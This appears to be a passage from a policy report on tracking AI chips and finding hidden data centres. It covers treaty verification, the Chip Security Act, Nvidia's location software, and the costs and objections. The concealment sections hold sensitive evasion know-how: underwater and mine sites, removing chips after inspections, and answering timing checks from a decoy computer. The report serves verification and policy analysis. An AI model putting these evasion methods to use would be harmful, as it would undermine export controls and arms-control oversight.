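Searches also find more when more effort goes into them. Koopmanschap and Barten reported that Epoch AI had located about 15% of the world's AI chips. By September 2026, Epoch AI's catalogue covered an estimated 44% of computing capacity across 86 sites, according to its *AI data centers*, and by 3 December it covered 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is probably uncatalogued rather than hidden. But Epoch AI says it may miss many sites below 100 MW, and its searches rely heavily on permits, news and company statements, which a secret site would try to avoid.

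### What electricity records add

Most commercial buildings use more power at some times of day than at others, while a data centre draws nearly the same amount around the clock. Utility records can reveal such a flat load, but data centres are not the only customers that have one. Koopmanschap and Barten compared each size of site with the customers it would resemble:

| H100-equivalents | Continuous load | Data centres worldwide at or above that load | Other customers with a similar load |
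|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
| 100 | 100 kW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Mid-sized businesses, of which the United States has millions |

The 10 MW count is probably too low because it misses some company-owned data centres and some in China. The United States alone also has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites. The range for 1 MW is wide because nobody has counted data centres of that size, so Koopmanschap and Barten could only place the number between the counts for larger and smaller sites.

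If one inspection team could visit 100 sites a year, inspecting 1,325 data centres in a year would take about 13 teams, and inspecting 30,000 would take 300. Checking every 100 kW customer would be impractical. Combining electricity records with satellite images shortens the list, because each can show things the other doesn't. A building that looks like a warehouse but draws 10 MW day and night would be worth visiting, even though neither the image nor the electricity bill would be conclusive.

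All this requires the utility to hand over its records. A government looking for smuggled chips on its own territory can order its utilities to do that. When the search is meant to verify a treaty, however, the utility may answer to the state that is hiding the chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) suggests obtaining grid data by espionage or placing devices that measure grid activity.

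A state can also avoid the grid, for example by putting the data centre inside a power plant. Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. Even a small reactor could power 10,000 H100s.

### When someone is hiding the site

The size limits above assume that the owner is not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

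Other judgements differ, partly because they make different assumptions about who is searching. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says data centres with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and those with 10,000 probably relatively easy. It describes detection as uncertain at 1,000 chips and says it would probably be difficult below 100. But under that draft treaty each government searches its own territory, where it can compel owners to report, read distributors' sales records and interview technicians. A government that wanted to cheat could deliberately search badly.

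Scher and Thiergart assume such a government and think it could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips. The cluster would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. Twenty of these clusters would hold 100,000 chips, and newer methods of training across distant sites might let them work on one model. Scher and Thiergart think a state would accept splitting the work this way even if it raised the cost by 30%.

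Heat is the hardest thing to hide on land. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images especially promising for that reason, but they note that an operator could pump the heat into a large body of water. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined the extreme version, a sunken site of 100,000 H100-equivalents drawing 150 to 200 MW. The rise in water temperature is roughly

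heat released ÷ (heat capacity of the water × width of the site × depth of mixing × speed of the current).

If a site 100 m wide releases 200 MW of heat that mixes into 10 m of water, a current of only 0.17 m a second keeps the temperature rise to 0.3°C. A satellite would be unlikely to detect this because it is within the sea's natural variation. Detecting the hum of the site's transformers would require sensors within about 5 to 20 km, usually inside the suspect state's waters.

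Building such a site would be much easier to notice than running it. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cable it would need, and satellites can track them. Ships would also have to return for repairs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Some common faults in such clusters need someone to unplug and reseat a part by hand.

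Teague and colleagues therefore think a cheat would do better on land. A mine could hold the chips and their power supply, and the digging would pass for mining. An ordinary industrial building would be easier still, because its deliveries and staff would look normal. Sensors that pick up vibration from pumps and compressors might confirm a suspected underground site, but they have to be close by, and damping could hide the vibration.

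Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on a single open analysis, the classifier. That analysis is evidence that outsiders can find sites of that size, but it doesn't prove that smaller ones escape detection, and intelligence agencies may do better with unpublished methods. It also provides no evidence about disguised sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe active concealment as under-investigated.

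### How much could be hidden?

Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million H100-equivalents to remain untraced. They treat this number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, because a hidden cluster cannot contain more chips than are unaccounted for.

The bound is too loose to be reassuring. The table below shows how long hidden chips would take to exceed three of the proposed limits on a single training run, at a third of an H100's peak speed.

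| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 50 minutes | 8 hours | 5 weeks |
| 100,000 | 8 hours | 3.5 days | 11 months |
| 10,000 | 3.5 days | 5 weeks | 9.5 years |
| 1,000 | 5 weeks | 11 months | 95 years |
| 100 | 11 months | 9.5 years | 950 years |

Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a checker mainly has to find sites of around 100,000 chips or more, which are the hardest to conceal. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a site with no more cooling equipment than a hospital could exceed it in five weeks. Enforcing this lowest limit therefore requires finding sites that are too small to detect with satellites or utility records.

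The bound could also be wrong, because a chip with a known owner could still be hidden. A government could seize chips from a company on its territory and move them, and the registry would reveal this only when the company failed to produce them. The estimate of a million is also uncertain, since Epoch AI puts the number of H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at up to 1.6 million.

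Every chip that ships before registration begins widens the gap further, because it adds to the stock that a checker has to trace. The estimates also leave out some makers. Epoch AI counts chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, which it believes make up the vast majority, but omits the smaller numbers that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. This omission is minor today but would matter more if a country with its own chip industry stayed outside the agreement, because its output would keep adding to the unlisted stock.

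The third group is consumer GPUs, the graphics cards in gaming computers, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis. Cryptocurrency miners have shown that people can pool computing hardware on a large scale. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice an attempt to pool gaming cards for training, but monitoring the cards themselves would intrude on their owners' privacy.

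### Fewer chips for the same model

Checkers have to find smaller and smaller sites as algorithms improve. A 2024 estimate, used in the draft treaty and by Scher and Thiergart, is that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024.

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 100,000 H100s today. If that number keeps falling about threefold a year, the capability would need about 11,000 in two years, close to the limit of the satellite classifier, and about 1,200 in four years. After six years it would need about 140, which would nearly fit in one container.

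Algorithms can also improve suddenly. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another advance of that size would reduce a 10,000-chip requirement to about 1,400 with little warning. The draft therefore restricts some AI research as well as training. Scher and Thiergart add that automating AI research could make algorithms improve faster than threefold a year.

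Newer chips would make hidden sites even smaller. Scher and Thiergart cite a gain of about 1.6 times a year in computing per watt. Together with better algorithms, this would cut the power needed for a given capability almost fivefold a year, from 100 MW to about 4 MW in two years. But new chips would have to reach the hidden site. If registration from the factory onwards works, a cheater would have only ageing chips, and the power needed would fall only as algorithms improve.

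This matters a great deal to an agreement that tries to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger. An agreement that only tracks the most capable models is affected much less, because whoever has the most computing power can also use the better algorithms.

### What people and paperwork have revealed

Most of what outsiders know about missing chips comes from court cases and people who talked to reporters, as in the diversion cases that Epoch AI collected. Online listings are another source. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for chips under American export controls. The stock figures that some sellers gave implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

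This evidence is useful for export control because it can expose a seller or a route, but it is much less useful for finding a hidden data centre. Epoch AI's table of cases lists sellers and quantities but not the buildings where the chips ended up.

Insiders could fill that gap. Wasil and colleagues count contractors and local residents as possible informants, and recommend rewards, legal protection and anonymous reporting channels. They cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a precedent, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch helped secure a $415 million settlement and received $83 million in total.

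A large project is more likely to leak than a small one. If each person who knew about a secret site had a 1% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of exposure within a year would be 87% for a site known to 200 people and 18% for one known to 20. The 1% is only an illustration, and the real figure could be far lower in a state that watches its staff closely. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise expect less information to be available about smaller sites, because they employ fewer people and attract less attention.

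Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, because a state might block its employees from contacting a checker. Inspectors cannot interview staff at a building they do not know about, but they could start by keeping track of researchers. The draft treaty estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, so a checker might notice if a group of them stopped publishing or left their known employers.

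Suppliers are another source of evidence, because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' public statements and private documents to look for undeclared sites. Wasil and colleagues would compare customs records with the known needs of declared sites and question any surge of imports beyond those needs. A state that makes its own chips, or collects older ones, would leave less evidence.

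Human sources can also be slow. Epoch AI notes that in the Super Micro case, the public indictment came long after the American government put a hold on shipments to the buyer. An investigator building a criminal case can wait, but if a treaty sets a low limit, a hidden site could finish a forbidden run within days.

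## What do governments and chipmakers require, and what are the objections?

Until recently, few owners of exported AI chips had to keep showing where the chips were. The main exceptions were foreign data centres that BIS, part of the US Commerce Department, had approved in advance. Three changes came within two weeks in late 2026. A Commerce rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November. On 30 November Nvidia announced that some foreign customers would have to run its tracking software, and on 3 December congressional leaders finished clearing a location requirement for the annual defence bill.

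### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) described the House bill as a response to reports that restricted chips were reaching China. The strictest version, the Senate text published by the U.S. Congress, gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. In August, an amendment put before the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) extended the deadline to a year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill 42–0 in March 2026 (on the 26th, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In June, Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a further revision to the House defence bill.

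| Version | Time for Commerce to act | What an exported chip would need | Reports of suspected diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, May 2025 | 180 days | Location verification | Exporters must report |
| House amendment, August 2025 | One year | A mechanism that permits location verification | Licence holders must report |
| House amendment, June 2026 | One year, after a study | A mechanism that shows whether it went to a forbidden country | Commerce may require reports |

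By November the Senate's defence bill contained the Act and two related measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Support grew after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possible diversion. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November.

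Senator Tim Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve adding the three measures, and he did so on 3 December. Eastland reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that the negotiators made minimal changes. In early December they had not yet released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law. The rest of this section is based on the June version, and the final details may differ.

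### Which chips, and what counts as proof

The June text covers AI chips and servers in certain export control categories, along with close equivalents, but only if their makers design or market them for data centres. It excludes gaming cards, ordinary processors, network switches and every chip inside the United States. The requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip already installed in Malaysia would therefore not be covered until someone transferred or re-exported it.

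The text also places no duty on factories that make chips but do not design them, which leaves open one known route for obtaining chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. Timing signals from Nvidia's chips would not have detected or prevented this.

Commerce would have to require a mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under an American arms embargo or any other that Commerce adds. Four kinds of mechanism qualify:

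- regular audits or stock counts at the approved site;
- regular statements that all chips are accounted for, from an American company or another that Commerce considers reliable, as long as an American company continuously controls the chips' operation, repair and disposal;
- signal timing with a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that the chip has not been diverted.

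So the Act does not require every chip to report its location, although supporters and opponents often describe it that way. An American cloud company could instead vouch for its own data centres abroad, and a foreign one could accept an auditor's visits. Both options are sensible for sites without an outside connection, but the Act does not define how often "regular" visits must take place. If auditors came once a year, the loss of a chip removed at a random moment between visits would go unnoticed for six months on average. Dealers reportedly supplied DeepSeek with chips that they removed after inspections, a method that works best when the next visit is far away.

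Reporting is also weaker than in the original bill. Commerce would be allowed, but not required, to make companies tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. Commerce could also choose to keep a registry of covered chips, with their locations and current users, and demand the information it needs from designers, sellers, distributors and others. The registry would omit chips in the United States, Huawei's chips and older exports that never move, so it could serve export control but not a treaty.

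Supporters often stress that the Act contains no kill switch, a way to disable a chip remotely. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, warns in its article *The Chip Security Act* that opponents may misrepresent it on this point. Under the June text, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a feature that limits where a chip will run) or any physical change to the hardware. But the text doesn't ban Commerce from requiring them, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers untouched, so foreign buyers have no assurance about later rules.

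Commerce could waive the requirements, but meeting all the conditions for a waiver looks difficult. It would have to find that the requirements unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other powers could not deal with a sufficient volume of competing foreign chips. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice, with figures to justify the decision.

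If the president signed the Act on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress a study of suitable methods by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and issue a final rule by the end of the year. It would have to study stronger mechanisms by the end of 2028, including the cost of defeating the existing ones at scale, and could take two more years to require them, so the first stricter rules might not arrive until the end of 2030. By then owners will have replaced many of today's chips, and the new ones could protect their keys better if designers started early.

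### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips' performance across data centres. According to Infobae, the company confirmed that the software could identify which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a small open-source program that the operator installs on each server. The program reads measurements from the chips, without changing any settings, and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the system uses these measurements and communication delay to judge whether chips are at their authorised locations. The software became generally available in May 2026 and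 supports Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, though only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips also sign a statement of their identity.

The missing signature for Hopper matters because smugglers have had the longest time to collect Hopper chips such as the H100. Without a signed reply, an operator could leave any computer in Singapore to answer the timing check and ship the chips elsewhere. Hopper chips can produce signed statements with other Nvidia software, so the gap is probably in the tool, not the hardware.

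On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the software. It will also continue visiting customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) and covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time of the announcement. That is more than the 80,000 chips in the Super Micro indictment, but only about 2.5% of the world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents, even if each tracked GPU is counted as five H100s.

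Three parties can see the results: the operator; Nvidia, whose cloud service receives the data; and BIS, when it audits a customer. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia gave no start date or list of covered models in its announcement, and did not say what would happen to an operator that refused or whether BIS would receive data outside audits.

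The requirement would be much stronger if it applied to every foreign buyer. The known diversion cases involve buyers such as resellers that never install the servers, appliance companies and universities, none of which are neoclouds. Nvidia could extend the duty to them through its sales contracts, but it did not do so in its announcement.

### Rented chips

Location checks cannot show who is using a chip over a network, so the US Commerce Department regulates rented chips separately. Its rule of 19 November requires a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that an operator may also need a licence to start supplying such a company with computing power from chips it already owns.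 Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* reports that Nvidia will apply the rule worldwide and supports efforts to write it into law.

Commerce based this rule on its power over the equipment, not on any power over renting. This makes the rule easier to challenge, which helps explain why Congress wants to add to it. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let Commerce require licences for remote access itself where it found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The AI Overwatch Act also addresses Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres.

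An operator whose chips pass every location check could still break the rule by signing a new customer. To enforce the rule, officials would need customer contracts, payment records and some idea of who owns the customer.

The new requirements would have caught some of the cases that investigators have described and missed others.

| Case | Chip Security Act | Nvidia's software requirement | Remote-access rule |
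|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro: servers allegedly sent on to China, replicas left behind | Signal timing would catch it; a careless audit might accept the replicas | Applies only if the buyer is a neocloud | Does not apply |
| Reported DeepSeek route: chips removed after inspection | Caught if checks are frequent | The chips fall silent, if the operator is a neocloud | Does not apply |
| INF Tech: a Chinese company renting 2,300 chips in Indonesia | Nothing to catch | Nothing to catch | A licence may be necessary, if this much computing counts as significant |

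### Rewards for informants and licences for chips

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would pay people who report smuggling and other export violations. The Foundation for American Innovation says that anonymous informants could receive 10% to 30% of the fines the government collects, the same range that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays. The reward would help most where chips cannot transmit data about themselves, for instance when workers in a warehouse are repacking servers. But the reward comes out of the fines collected, so someone who reports a shell company that has already emptied its bank account may receive nothing.

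Infobae reports that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, will propose a stricter law in 2027. Operators would need licences to run advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. Democrats take control of the House on 3 January, which should improve the plan's chances.

Under the Chip Security Act, officials have to investigate and find a chip that stops responding. Under Foster's licence scheme, a chip that failed a check could stop working, so a smuggled chip would lose much of its value unless the buyer could break the control. Mistakes would also harm honest owners far more. If 0.1% of 100,000 chips failed a monthly check for innocent reasons, officials would have 100 chips to ask about under the Act, but a strict licence scheme could stop 100 working chips. A state that wanted to train in secret would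 have strong reason to spend heavily on breaking the licence check, and if the weakness were in the firmware, it would need to succeed only once per chip model.

### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, used those words about the Act's requirements. It and other trade groups had also objected in 2025. Transformer quotes their letter asking Congress to arrange a full review of technical feasibility and standards before legislating.

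Foster gives a different account of Nvidia's view. He told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives said in technical discussions that they could of course do it, but never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, quotes Nvidia as saying that location verification in software is "technically feasible to develop". The fund also points out that the trade groups wanted the technology proven at global scale before anyone could require it, which would make that proof very hard to obtain.

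Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracks the location of AI chips in its own data centres for security. This is limited evidence that tracking would work against smuggling. Google owns the chips, the buildings and the network, so its system does not have to resist tampering by the operator. A smuggler or a foreign government would be trying to defeat the system from inside the building.

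It is now hard to argue that location verification is infeasible, since Nvidia requires some customers to use its own software. Critics can still fairly call it untested, because no published trial has evaluated a location system against an operator who was trying to cheat. The June text addresses much of the industry's complaint by putting a study first and requiring only techniques that are already feasible. Some critics had also argued that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years, but that objection is much less relevant now that the text rules out any mandate for new hardware.

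Nvidia also said in October 2026, according to Infobae, that the chip diversion uncovered by authorities and journalists was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. The known cases do not support this. If the allegations are accurate, those cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a seventh of the capacity that Epoch AI's estimates imply for China.

### What the cheapest method costs

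The most thorough comparison of costs comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which published *Tracking AI Chips* by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. *Tracking AI Chips* compares five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and technical ways of locating a chip, such as satellite positioning and signal timing. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four of its criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

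The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing in any scenario.

By a rough calculation, location verification could plausibly cost less than inspecting every chip. A worldwide network of landmarks would cost about $12.5 million a year in its most expensive version, or $12.50 a chip if it monitored a million chips. If an inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, as Shavit assumed, inspecting them all once would take 1,000 inspectors, and the same budget would pay each of them $12,500. Inspecting a sample would be far cheaper, but it would show only that chips are missing, not which ones.

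Agreement across 10 million scenarios shows that the result does not depend on exact prices or smuggling rates within the ranges CSET tried, but the result could still be wrong if all the scenarios shared a false assumption. Feldgoise also says that timing has serious limitations and recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads. No one can say how many smugglers the extra cost of evasion would deter.

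CSET is stricter than Congress about what should count as location verification. It would accept any method that met its four criteria, while the Act would also accept a company's statement about its own chips. Avellar and Grunewald rated the random return of chips as highly effective, but CSET found that mail-in inspections fell short on security, possibly because an owner with a day or two to respond could fly a chip in from another country. A shorter deadline would make that harder, but honest owners would also miss it more often.

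### Spies, hackers and false alarms

In a timing check, the chip signs a random number, and its reply shows the landmark only that a particular chip responded within a certain time. Supporters are right that this exposes none of the data on the chip.

Fleet Intelligence collects much more than that, because Nvidia built it to monitor performance. Power and utilisation readings can reveal what a chip is doing, as Rahman and Tajdari showed with their classifier. A rival cloud company or a foreign intelligence service would value a database that combined such readings with the location of 100,000 GPUs. A tool for export control could avoid most of the risk by sending only the signed replies and leaving performance data on the operator's servers.

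For the later, stronger mechanisms, the Act requires Commerce to give priority to confidentiality and cybersecurity in their design and to study whether each one would introduce new vulnerabilities. For the first round, the only security provision is that Commerce need not require anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's security.

False alarms are easier to manage. The text allows a reasonable time to repair a broken mechanism before anyone must report it, and repeated checks rule out most failures with innocent causes. Honest sites with slow connections or near a forbidden border are harder cases. Voltgrid News cites CSET's finding that timing is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is accurate enough for Singapore, which is 2,600 km from Shenzhen, but Commerce would probably need audits for sites a short drive from a forbidden country. The Act allows this, since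 its requirements can vary by region and by company.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a location means little without its context. A GPU in Singapore might be running services for an American company or be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with Chinese ties. This is a good argument for checking customers as well, but the case for location checks still holds, because officials who don't know whether the chip is in Singapore cannot sensibly ask who is using it there.

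### Honest buyers and lost sales

Most of the work would fall on law-abiding foreign companies. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia could usually satisfy the Act with its own statements, while a Malaysian rival would need audits or timing software unless Commerce declared the company reliable. Nvidia's software requirement also applies only to non-US neoclouds. Data protection laws may add to the burden, since some countries limit what information can leave, and the Act would require Commerce to explain how its rules could work there.

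In return, compliant buyers might get easier access to chips. The Act would have Commerce recommend whether exporters could ship to more countries if their chips carried security mechanisms. Burga cites a precedent in which BIS made one kind of advance approval for foreign buyers depend on proof that the chips had not left the destination country. This exchange would be fair, but Commerce could impose the checks without easing the old restrictions.

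Huang and his allies have long argued that export curbs give the Chinese market to Huawei. That argument mainly concerns sales bans, and Nvidia already tells investors to expect no revenue from China. Tracking could reduce Nvidia's sales elsewhere if buyers in the Gulf or South-East Asia came to prefer chips without it. The size of this effect is unknown. Those buyers would have to accept worse hardware to avoid the checks, and Huawei's ability to supply them at scale is limited, but the risk will grow as Chinese chips improve.

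### China's objection

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called serious security issues in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for sale in China. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's statement, which said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology". Nvidia replied that its chips contained no kill switches or back doors. The Chip Security Act had been before Congress for two months, and the publication Transformer thinks it helped prompt the complaint.

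No public evidence supports the claim about remote shutdown. The claim about tracking is harder to dismiss now that Fleet Intelligence can tell Nvidia what country a chip is in. Unlike a hidden back door, the software runs only if an operator installs it, and the operator can read its source code. But operators cannot inspect Nvidia's cloud service in the same way, and outsiders know little about the firmware that produces the signed statements, so a suspicious government would find it hard to check Nvidia's assurance.

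Foster's licensing plan would make the suspicion much more reasonable, because someone in the United States may be able to stop a chip that has to verify a licence before it connects. The June text rules out mandating such a feature, but a later Congress could reverse that, and governments that buy thousands of chips will consider what could change over the hardware's whole life.

The United States can enforce export controls even if China distrusts location verification. It aims to keep restricted chips out of China, and for that it needs the cooperation of operators in countries that still want to buy them. A treaty would require China to accept the verification results, including those for chips in the United States. Currently, an American company issues the keys, runs the cloud service and shares data with an American agency, while the Act exempts every chip on American soil. Chinese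 negotiators would presumably demand that chips in the United States respond to landmark servers that China helps to run. Neither the Act nor Nvidia's software requirement would provide for this.
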